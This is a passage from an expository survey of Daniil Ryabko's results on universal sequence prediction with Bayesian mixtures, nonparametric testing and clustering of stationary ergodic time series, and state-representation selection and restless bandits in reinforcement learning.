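Ryabko showed that all three problems have a solution for processes with finite memory. For stationary processes, the realizable problem has a solution but the fully non-realizable one does not. This left the middle case open, which is perhaps the most natural one for someone who uses a stationary model without fully believing in it.

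Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process*, showed that this case has no solution either. Their proof constructs a stationary predictor for each individual sequence x. A hidden counter starts at 1, moves from j to j + 1 with probability j²/(j + 1)², and otherwise returns to 1. When the counter is at j, the process outputs the j-th symbol of x. The counter's average return time to 1 is finite, so the process has a stationary version. The counter climbs from 1 to n without a fall with probability 1/n², so the process loses only about 2 log n bits when predicting the first n symbols of x, or 21 bits for the first 1,000. A predictor that succeeded wherever some stationary predictor does would therefore have to succeed on every sequence, which is impossible.

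The same proof shows that no solution exists for hidden Markov chains, in which the observations depend on an unseen state, if the number of states is countably infinite. A solution exists if the number of states is finite. In the earlier paper, Ryabko had conjectured that the middle case was solvable for chains with countably many states but not for the class of all stationary processes, and he was right only about the stationary processes.

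### Where every mixture fails

For the middle case, Ryabko proved that if there is a solution, some countable mixture over C is one. He conjectured that this fails in the fully non-realizable case, and proved it in *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016). For some class C, there is a predictor whose regret against C grows more slowly than the number of steps on any data, while every mixture over C, including those with a continuous prior, has linear regret on some data.

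The construction starts from a coin β that produces a one with probability 1/3 and a zero otherwise. A sequence is typical if its frequency of ones converges to 1/3 at roughly the speed expected from β. Each typical sequence x has a predictor μₓ that forecasts exactly like β while the data agree with x. If the data ever depart from x, μₓ predicts the symbol 2 with certainty from then on. The class C consists of all these predictors.

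Now let the data be one typical sequence x. Its symbols are fixed, so the true probability of each is 1, and β loses about 0.918 bits per step, the entropy of the coin. The best member of C is μₓ, which makes the same forecasts as β and has the same loss. Ryabko matches C on any data with an equal mixture of three predictors: β, one that gives all three symbols equal odds, and one that covers every sequence ending in an unbroken run of 2s. However, β is neither a member of C nor a mixture of its members.

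A mixture over C has to pay twice. Only the members whose own sequence begins with the observed string x₁…xₙ still give it positive probability, so the mixture's probability for the string is

β(x₁…xₙ) · W(x₁…xₙ),

where W is the total prior weight of those members. The factor β costs 0.918 bits per step. There are about 2^(0.918n) typical strings of length n, and the prior has a total weight of 1 to divide among them, so on average W costs at least another 0.918 bits per step. The total is 1.84 bits, double the loss of the best member and worse than the 1.58 bits of equal odds on three symbols.

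This does not contradict the mixture theorem, because the theorem is about data from sources in C. C contains μₓ rather than the typical sequence x itself, and data generated by μₓ soon leave x by chance and then consist of 2s forever. A countable mixture over C predicts such data well, as the theorem requires. The example also falls outside the middle case, because even the best member's error does not vanish on a typical sequence.

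The class must also be uncountable for this problem to arise, because with a countable C, the mixture's regret against the k-th member is at most log(1/wₖ) on any data. Most work on combining expert forecasts deals with finite or countable sets, so it avoids the problem.

Ryabko argues that other standard ways of combining predictors have the same problem as Bayesian methods. Each member of C already gives the data so little probability that any further penalty for choosing among members is too much, and these other methods impose a penalty similar to the Bayesian one. This is plausible for the example, but Ryabko's proof covers only mixtures.

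### How much a mixture can lose

The original theorem assumes that some predictor's error vanishes. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, dropped this assumption. A predictor's worst-case loss is its highest long-run average loss over the sources in C, and the *minimax loss* is the lowest worst-case loss that predictors can reach. For every class C, some countable mixture of sources in C attains the minimax loss. The earlier construction would have guaranteed only twice this loss, which matters only when the minimax loss is above zero.

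Suppose C consists of the typical sequences from the counterexample, each treated as a source. The minimax loss is then 0.918 bits per step, and a countable mixture of single sequences achieves it. The data are the same as in the counterexample, but here their sources belong to C. Ryabko's more practical examples include sources whose behaviour changes abruptly at unpredictable moments, and sources that are predictable only after certain events, such as a fall in prices.

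These results describe the limit of infinitely many observations, and a mixture could in principle do very badly before then. Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, ruled this out. For any class C and any predictor ρ, there is a countable mixture ν over C such that

Lₙ(μ, ν) ≤ Lₙ(μ, ρ) + 8 log n + O(log log n)

for every source μ in C and every n, where Lₙ is the expected total loss over n steps. The leading term is about 80 bits after 1,000 steps and 160 after a million, or 0.08 and 0.00016 bits per step. For hard classes this is a small price. For coins it is large, since Laplace's rule loses only about 10 bits in total over 1,000 tosses.

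Some extra loss is unavoidable. Let C contain all binary sequences that are zero from some point on, and let ρ always give even odds, so its loss after n steps is n bits. Because C is countable, a mixture over it has bounded loss on each sequence. But any mixture places almost all its weight on sequences that become all zeros early. For large n, little weight is left for the 2ⁿ possible beginnings of sequences that become all zeros later. On some of these, the mixture's loss exceeds ρ's by an amount that grows without bound as n increases. This growth can be arbitrarily slow, so Ryabko left open whether the log n term is necessary.

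### The 2020 book and its open problems

In the book, Ryabko presents all of this as a single theory, in which C can be either a set of possible sources or a set of predictors to compete with. The theory leads to the advice that a modeller should choose a class large enough to contain the source, even if the error can then no longer vanish. The modeller can treat whatever is unknown about the source as an arbitrary sequence, for which even odds are a good prior. Some mixture is then certain to be optimal, whereas with a smaller class, every combination of its members might be useless.

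The advice is sound as a precaution, but the counterexample behind it is artificial. Mixtures achieve vanishing regret for coins and finite-memory processes, even on arbitrary data. Modellers have no general test for whether a mixture will do so for a given class.

A more serious limit is that the theorems show where to look for a predictor but give no algorithm for finding one. The proofs build the mixture from ρ, a good predictor for C, so anyone who could carry out the construction would already have a good predictor. They also require a search through all of C at every length n, which may be impossible in practice. Even for the countable class of all computable measures, no program can compute the mixture.

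Ryabko gives a direct construction for some classes. It takes the highest probability that any member of C gives each string of length n, then divides these maxima by their sum, cₙ, to get a forecast for length n. Mixing the forecasts over all lengths gives a predictor whose average error is at most (log cₙ)/n, plus a term of order (log n)/n. For coins, cₙ is at most n + 1, so the error vanishes. For stationary processes, cₙ is at least 2ⁿ/n, and the method fails. A consistent predictor exists for them, but its error can shrink arbitrarily slowly, depending on the source.

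Ryabko ends the book with a list of open problems. The most important for applications is to find a general method for choosing a good prior. Others are to determine which classes have a given minimax loss and for which classes a mixture can achieve the smallest possible regret. The mixture theorems assume a finite set of possible observations and rely on the fact that, under both error measures, a good predictor stays good in the long run when mixed with another. Ryabko asks how far these theorems extend to infinite sets and other error measures. There was also no finite-time bound yet for the middle case.

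## What did the work on time series and reinforcement learning in Lille add?

In Lille, Ryabko asked what one can learn from a source, besides forecasts, knowing only that it is stationary and ergodic. The frequency of every pattern then converges, but possibly very slowly. He found that one can still sort recordings by their source, but cannot decide in general whether two recordings have the same source. Similarly, an agent in reinforcement learning cannot test whether its description of the environment is right, so it has to judge the description by the rewards it brings.

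### A distance between sources

The *distributional distance* compares how often two sources produce each pattern, and gives short patterns more weight. For sources ρ₁ and ρ₂ with finitely many symbols, Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, defines it as

d(ρ₁, ρ₂) = Σₖ wₖ Σ_B |ρ₁(B) − ρ₂(B)|,

where the inner sum runs over all patterns B of length k, and wₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)). The weights add up to 1, so the distance lies between 0 and 2. For real-valued data, small cubes take the place of the patterns.

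To estimate the distance from two recordings, one replaces the probabilities with observed frequencies. For example, the sequences 01010101 and 00110011 each have four ones, so patterns of length 1 contribute nothing. Among the seven overlapping pairs in the first sequence, 01 occurs four times and 10 three times. In the second, 00, 01 and 11 occur twice each and 10 once. Each of the four frequencies differs by 2/7, for a total of 8/7, which is multiplied by the weight 1/6 to give 0.19. The sequences have no pattern of length 3 in common, so that length contributes 2/12, or 0.17. The estimate up to length 3 is therefore 0.36. For two sources that repeat these patterns forever, the exact distance is 5/6, most of which comes from patterns longer than 3.

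In a recording of n symbols, patterns much longer than log n rarely occur twice, so it makes sense to consider only patterns up to about that length. The computing time then grows only slightly faster than n.

The estimate converges to the true distance for any two stationary ergodic sources, because the frequency of each pattern converges and all patterns longer than K together contribute at most 2/(K + 1). However, the frequencies can converge arbitrarily slowly, so one can't say in advance how long a recording must be to reach a given accuracy. The clustering and change-point methods based on this distance have the same limitation.

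### Clustering recordings by source

Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Nonparametric Statistical Inference for Ergodic Processes*, showed how to tell which of two different sources produced a recording, given one other recording from each source. Their method picks the source whose recording is closer to the recording in question. With probability 1, the answer is correct once all three recordings are long enough.

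Ryabko (2010), in *Clustering processes*, extended the idea to any number of recordings from k different sources, where k is known:

1. Take the first recording as the first centre.
2. Add the recording that is farthest from its nearest centre as a new centre, and repeat until there are k centres.
3. Assign every other recording to the nearest centre.

If any two sources are at least 0.8 apart and every recording is long enough for its frequencies to be within 0.1 of its source, then two recordings of the same source are at most 0.2 apart, and two of different sources are at least 0.6 apart. Step 2 therefore picks one recording from each source, and step 3 makes no mistakes. With finitely many recordings, a similar separation eventually holds with probability 1 as the recordings get longer, whatever the distance between the sources.

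The method allows the recordings to depend on one another, as prices on the same stock exchange do. For 1,000 recordings and five sources, it needs about 5,000 distance calculations, whereas comparing every pair would take almost 500,000.

Ryabko also worked with Khaleghi, Mary and Preux on the case where recordings grow over time and new ones keep arriving. If some of the k sources have not appeared yet, step 2 splits one source into two clusters. Their algorithm therefore clusters the first N recordings for many values of N and combines the results in a weighted average. For any fixed set of recordings, the grouping is eventually correct.

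### Why no test can tell whether two sources are the same

Ryabko (2008) proved in *An impossibility result for process discrimination* that, with only two independent recordings, no test can decide in general whether they come from the same stationary ergodic source. This is true even if the probability of a correct answer only has to tend to 1 as the recordings get longer.

The proof takes any test that supposedly meets this demand and constructs a source on which it fails. The source has a hidden counter that returns to 0 with probability 0.99 at each step and otherwise goes up by one. Its output depends on the height of the counter:

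1. Let the output be 1 at every height. Two recordings of this source are identical, so by some time t₀ the test answers "same" with probability at least 99 per cent.
2. Make two versions of the source that differ only above a height the counter cannot reach from 0 by time t₀. Up there, one version produces zeros and the other ones. These are different sources, so by some later time t₁ the test answers "different" with probability at least 99 per cent.
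3. Merge the versions into one source with a hidden switch, which a fair coin sets to one version or the other. The coin is tossed again only when the counter reaches a height that it cannot reach from 0 by time t₁. Half the time, two recordings of the merged source have different switch settings and look just like recordings of two different sources. At time t₁ the test therefore answers "different" with probability close to 1/2.
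4. The merged source is still a single source, so the test must eventually return to "same". Repeat the construction from step 2 at greater heights.

In the limit, this produces one source on which the test does not converge. Given two recordings of that source, the test's probability of wrongly answering "different" falls below 3 per cent and rises above 48 per cent infinitely often.

A consistent estimate of the distance cannot show whether two recordings come from the same source, because an estimate of 0.01 may come from one source or from two sources that are 0.01 apart. Without a known speed of convergence, no threshold separates these cases. Clustering with a known number of clusters, k, avoids the problem because it only requires comparing distances with each other. If k is unknown, clustering is impossible even for two recordings, since choosing between one cluster and two requires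 deciding whether they share a source.

A threshold does work with a known bound on the source's *mixing rate*, the speed at which distant parts of a sequence become independent. The algorithm then doesn't need k. But such a bound is hard to justify from data, and users often don't know k either. Given the wrong k, the first algorithm still returns k clusters without warning.

### Finding where a source changes

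The same distinction applies to a single recording whose source changes partway through. No method can decide in general whether a change has occurred, but if there is exactly one, an estimator can estimate its position by trying every split not too near either end and picking the one with the largest distance between the two parts.

Suppose the source changes halfway through a recording, but one splits the recording a quarter of the way through. A third of the second part then comes from the old source, so the differences in frequency between the parts are only two thirds as large as they would be with the correct split. As the recording gets longer, the error in the estimated position shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the total length, though it may still be many steps.

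An earlier method for stationary ergodic sources could locate a change only if the frequencies of single symbols changed. It could not locate a switch from 010101… to 00110011…, where only the longer patterns differ. Using the distributional distance removes this restriction.

If a recording contains several changes and their number is known, one can cut it into short pieces, find a candidate in each and keep the candidates with the largest differences between the data on either side. If the number is unknown, the candidates can still be ranked by these differences. For long enough recordings, the true changes come first, but one can't tell from the ranking how many there are.

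Knowing the number of different sources solves this problem. Ryabko gives the example of a text in which two authors each wrote many passages. One first lists too many candidate changes, then clusters the resulting segments into two groups and discards any boundary between segments of the same group. This recovers the number and positions of the changes, provided one knows a minimum length for the passages as a share of the text.

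### Which hypotheses can be tested

The impossibility result concerns one particular question, and Ryabko also looked for a general rule. A test chooses between two hypotheses, H₀ and H₁, each of which is a set of possible sources. A Type I error rejects H₀ when it is true, and a Type II error accepts H₀ when H₁ is true. The 2019 book distinguishes three kinds of consistency:

- *Uniform* consistency means that for every α > 0 there is a sample size beyond which the probability of error is below α for all sources in both hypotheses.
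- *Asymmetric* consistency means that for any chosen α, the probability of a Type I error is at most α at every sample size, and for each source in H₁ the test makes only finitely many Type II errors, with probability 1.
- *Asymptotic* consistency means that for each source in either hypothesis, the test makes only finitely many errors, with probability 1.

For example, a uniform test can distinguish a fair coin from all coins with a bias of at least 0.6. No uniform test can distinguish it from all unfair coins, because some are almost fair, but an asymmetric test can. If the hypotheses are swapped, so that H₀ contains the unfair coins and H₁ the fair one, only an asymptotic test exists. To keep Type I errors rare for every slightly unfair coin, an asymmetric test would have to accept H₀ for the fair coin too.

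For stationary sources, the limits of H₀ also matter. The *closure* of H₀ contains H₀ and every process that members of H₀ can approximate arbitrarily well in distributional distance. Such a limit may be non-ergodic, like the process of drawing a coin from the bag and tossing it forever. Every stationary process amounts to a random draw of an ergodic source, and the distribution of this draw is the process's *ergodic decomposition*.

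In *A criterion for hypothesis testing for stationary processes*, Ryabko (2009) proved that, for sources with finitely many symbols, an asymmetric test of H₀ against all other stationary ergodic sources exists if and only if every process in the closure of H₀ is a mixture of members of H₀.

The condition is necessary because the probability of rejecting H₀ at any fixed sample size varies continuously with the source. If this probability is at most α throughout H₀, it is also at most α for any limit of H₀. Suppose some limit draws a source outside H₀ with probability 0.2. As the sample grows, the test must reject nearly all such draws, so its probability of rejection under the limit becomes at least close to 0.2, which is impossible if α is 0.05.

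When the condition holds, Ryabko constructs a test that accepts H₀ if the sample is close enough to it in distributional distance. The threshold is the smallest that keeps Type I errors below α for every source in the closure. The test is not yet a practical algorithm, since it may require searching an arbitrary set of sources.

The criterion shows that one can test whether a source has a memory of at most k steps, or is a hidden Markov process with at most k states. Without a fixed bound k, one cannot test whether a source's memory is finite, because finite-memory sources approximate every stationary process.

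It also explains a surprising failure for Markov chains. Suppose one recording consists of 1,000 zeros and another of 1,000 ones. Both might come from the same chain, even though they differ at every position. If the chain starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and then switches about once in a million steps, two recordings of it will differ this way almost half the time. A test that rejected "same source" for such pairs, in either order, would therefore have a Type I error rate of nearly 50 per cent. An asymptotic test does exist for Markov chains, because it need not limit the error for all chains at once.

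Whether two recordings are independent is a different question, with partly different answers:

| Question | Consistency | I.i.d. | Markov | Stationary ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source? | Asymmetric | Test exists | No test | No test |
| Same source? | Asymptotic | Test exists | Test exists | No test |
| Independent? | Asymmetric | Test exists | Test exists | No test |
| Independent? | Asymptotic | Test exists | Test exists | Open in 2019 |

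Uniform tests are much rarer. No hypothesis has one against all other stationary ergodic sources, and a gap in distributional distance between the hypotheses may not make one possible. Suppose a source behaves like ν most of the time but like ρ for 1 per cent of it, in extremely long stretches. Its frequencies are close to those of ν, but any short sample has about a 1 per cent chance of looking exactly like one from ρ. Ryabko concluded that distributional distance is good for finding out which hypotheses are testable but poor for stating the hypotheses themselves.

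### Yao's proof

Ryabko conjectured in the book that if a uniform test exists for a pair of hypotheses, so does an asymmetric one, and that if an asymmetric test exists, so does an asymptotic one. Yao proved the first implication in *Uniform Testability Implies Asymmetric Testability* (August 2026).

A uniform test is not always asymmetric without modification. Suppose its worst-case error probability after n observations is 1/n. This tends to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the bound does not rule out infinitely many errors. The probability of a Type I error may also exceed α when n is small.

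Yao solves this by updating the test's answer only at chosen times and holding it in between. For α = 5 per cent, the allowed error can be 1.25 per cent at the first update, half that at the second, and so on. If the worst-case error after n observations is 1/n, the updates come after 80, 160, 320 observations and so on. Until the first update, the test always accepts H₀, so it cannot make a Type I error. No new error can arise between updates, and the allowed errors add up to 2.5 per cent, so the Type I error never exceeds α. Because this sum is finite, the test makes only finitely many errors with probability 1.

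The proof does not use stationarity or ergodicity, and it works for any pair of hypotheses that has a uniform test. Yao calls the contribution modest because others had already used the update-and-hold technique. The update times depend on the worst-case error, which may be impossible to compute, so the proof shows that a test exists but does not always provide one.

Yao does not address the second implication. One could try to lower α from one update to the next, but an asymmetric test has no single time by which its Type II errors stop for every source in H₁, so any schedule might lower α too quickly for some source.

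However, if H₁ contains every stationary ergodic source outside H₀, Ryabko's construction is enough. Its acceptance threshold tends to zero for every fixed α, so one can lower α slowly enough that the threshold still tends to zero. The Type I error probabilities then have a finite sum, and every source in H₁ eventually lies beyond the threshold. The difficulty arises when H₀ and H₁ together leave out some stationary ergodic sources.

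### Choosing a state representation

A reinforcement learner usually treats its environment as a Markov decision process, but in practice a single observation rarely contains everything relevant about the past. For example, a robot that watches a board game on video has to extract the state of the game, and several ways of doing so may look plausible. A *state representation* is a function that maps the history of observations, actions and rewards to one of finitely many states.

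Ryabko and colleagues assumed that the agent has a finite list of representations and that at least one makes the environment Markov. The agent doesn't know which one, or its probabilities and rewards. In the earlier work on value-stable environments, the agent knew the probabilities of every candidate environment. The agent also cannot test which representation is Markov, because the wrong ones may behave in any way, so the test has no usable alternative hypothesis.

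*Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Munos and Ryabko, 2013) presents the first algorithm, which dates from 2011. The agent tries each representation for a while as if it were correct, then uses the one with the best guaranteed reward, and switches if the reward falls too far below the estimate from the trial. A wrong representation does no harm as long as it yields high reward, so the agent never has to find out which one is right.

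The regret, measured against the best policy for the best Markov representation, grows like T^(2/3) over T steps, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent comes, roughly, from balancing two losses. Trials of m steps can lose reward of order m, and they leave an uncertainty of order 1/√m per step, which adds a loss of up to order T/√m over the remaining time. The two losses are equal when m is about T^(2/3).

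The bound also has a constant term that can be as large as 2^D, where D is the *diameter*, the expected time to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. With a diameter of 30, 2^D is about a billion, so the bound may not be useful until T is very large. The term is there because the agent has to guess the diameter.

In *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) replaced the separate trials with an optimistic method. Their agent calculates the highest average reward that each representation could still bring, given the data so far, and subtracts a penalty for complexity. It uses the representation with the highest resulting value and drops it if the actual rewards fall short.

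They give a regret bound of order √T, again up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate even for an agent that knows the right representation from the start. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for a million steps is 1,000, compared with 10,000 at the earlier rate of T^(2/3). The new bound also avoids the exponential term, but it is worse by a factor of about √(AB), where A is the number of actions and B the largest number of states in a representation. The bounds in both papers hold only if the list includes a correct representation.

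### Restless bandits

Radio channels are a practical example of restless bandits. Imagine two channels that are each free half the time and change only rarely. A device that can check only one channel at a time can transmit half the time if it stays on one channel, and about three quarters of the time if it switches whenever its channel is busy. In *Regret Bounds for Restless Markov Bandits* (2012), Ortner, Ryabko and colleagues therefore measured regret against the best switching policy, not the best single channel. Their algorithm records what it last saw on each channel and how long ago, and its regret after T steps is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. The bound includes the product of all the channels' diameters, so it weakens quickly as the number of channels grows. They also proved that no policy that scores each channel separately and picks the highest score is optimal in every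 such problem. A channel may be worth checking for the information alone, and the value of that information depends on the other channels.
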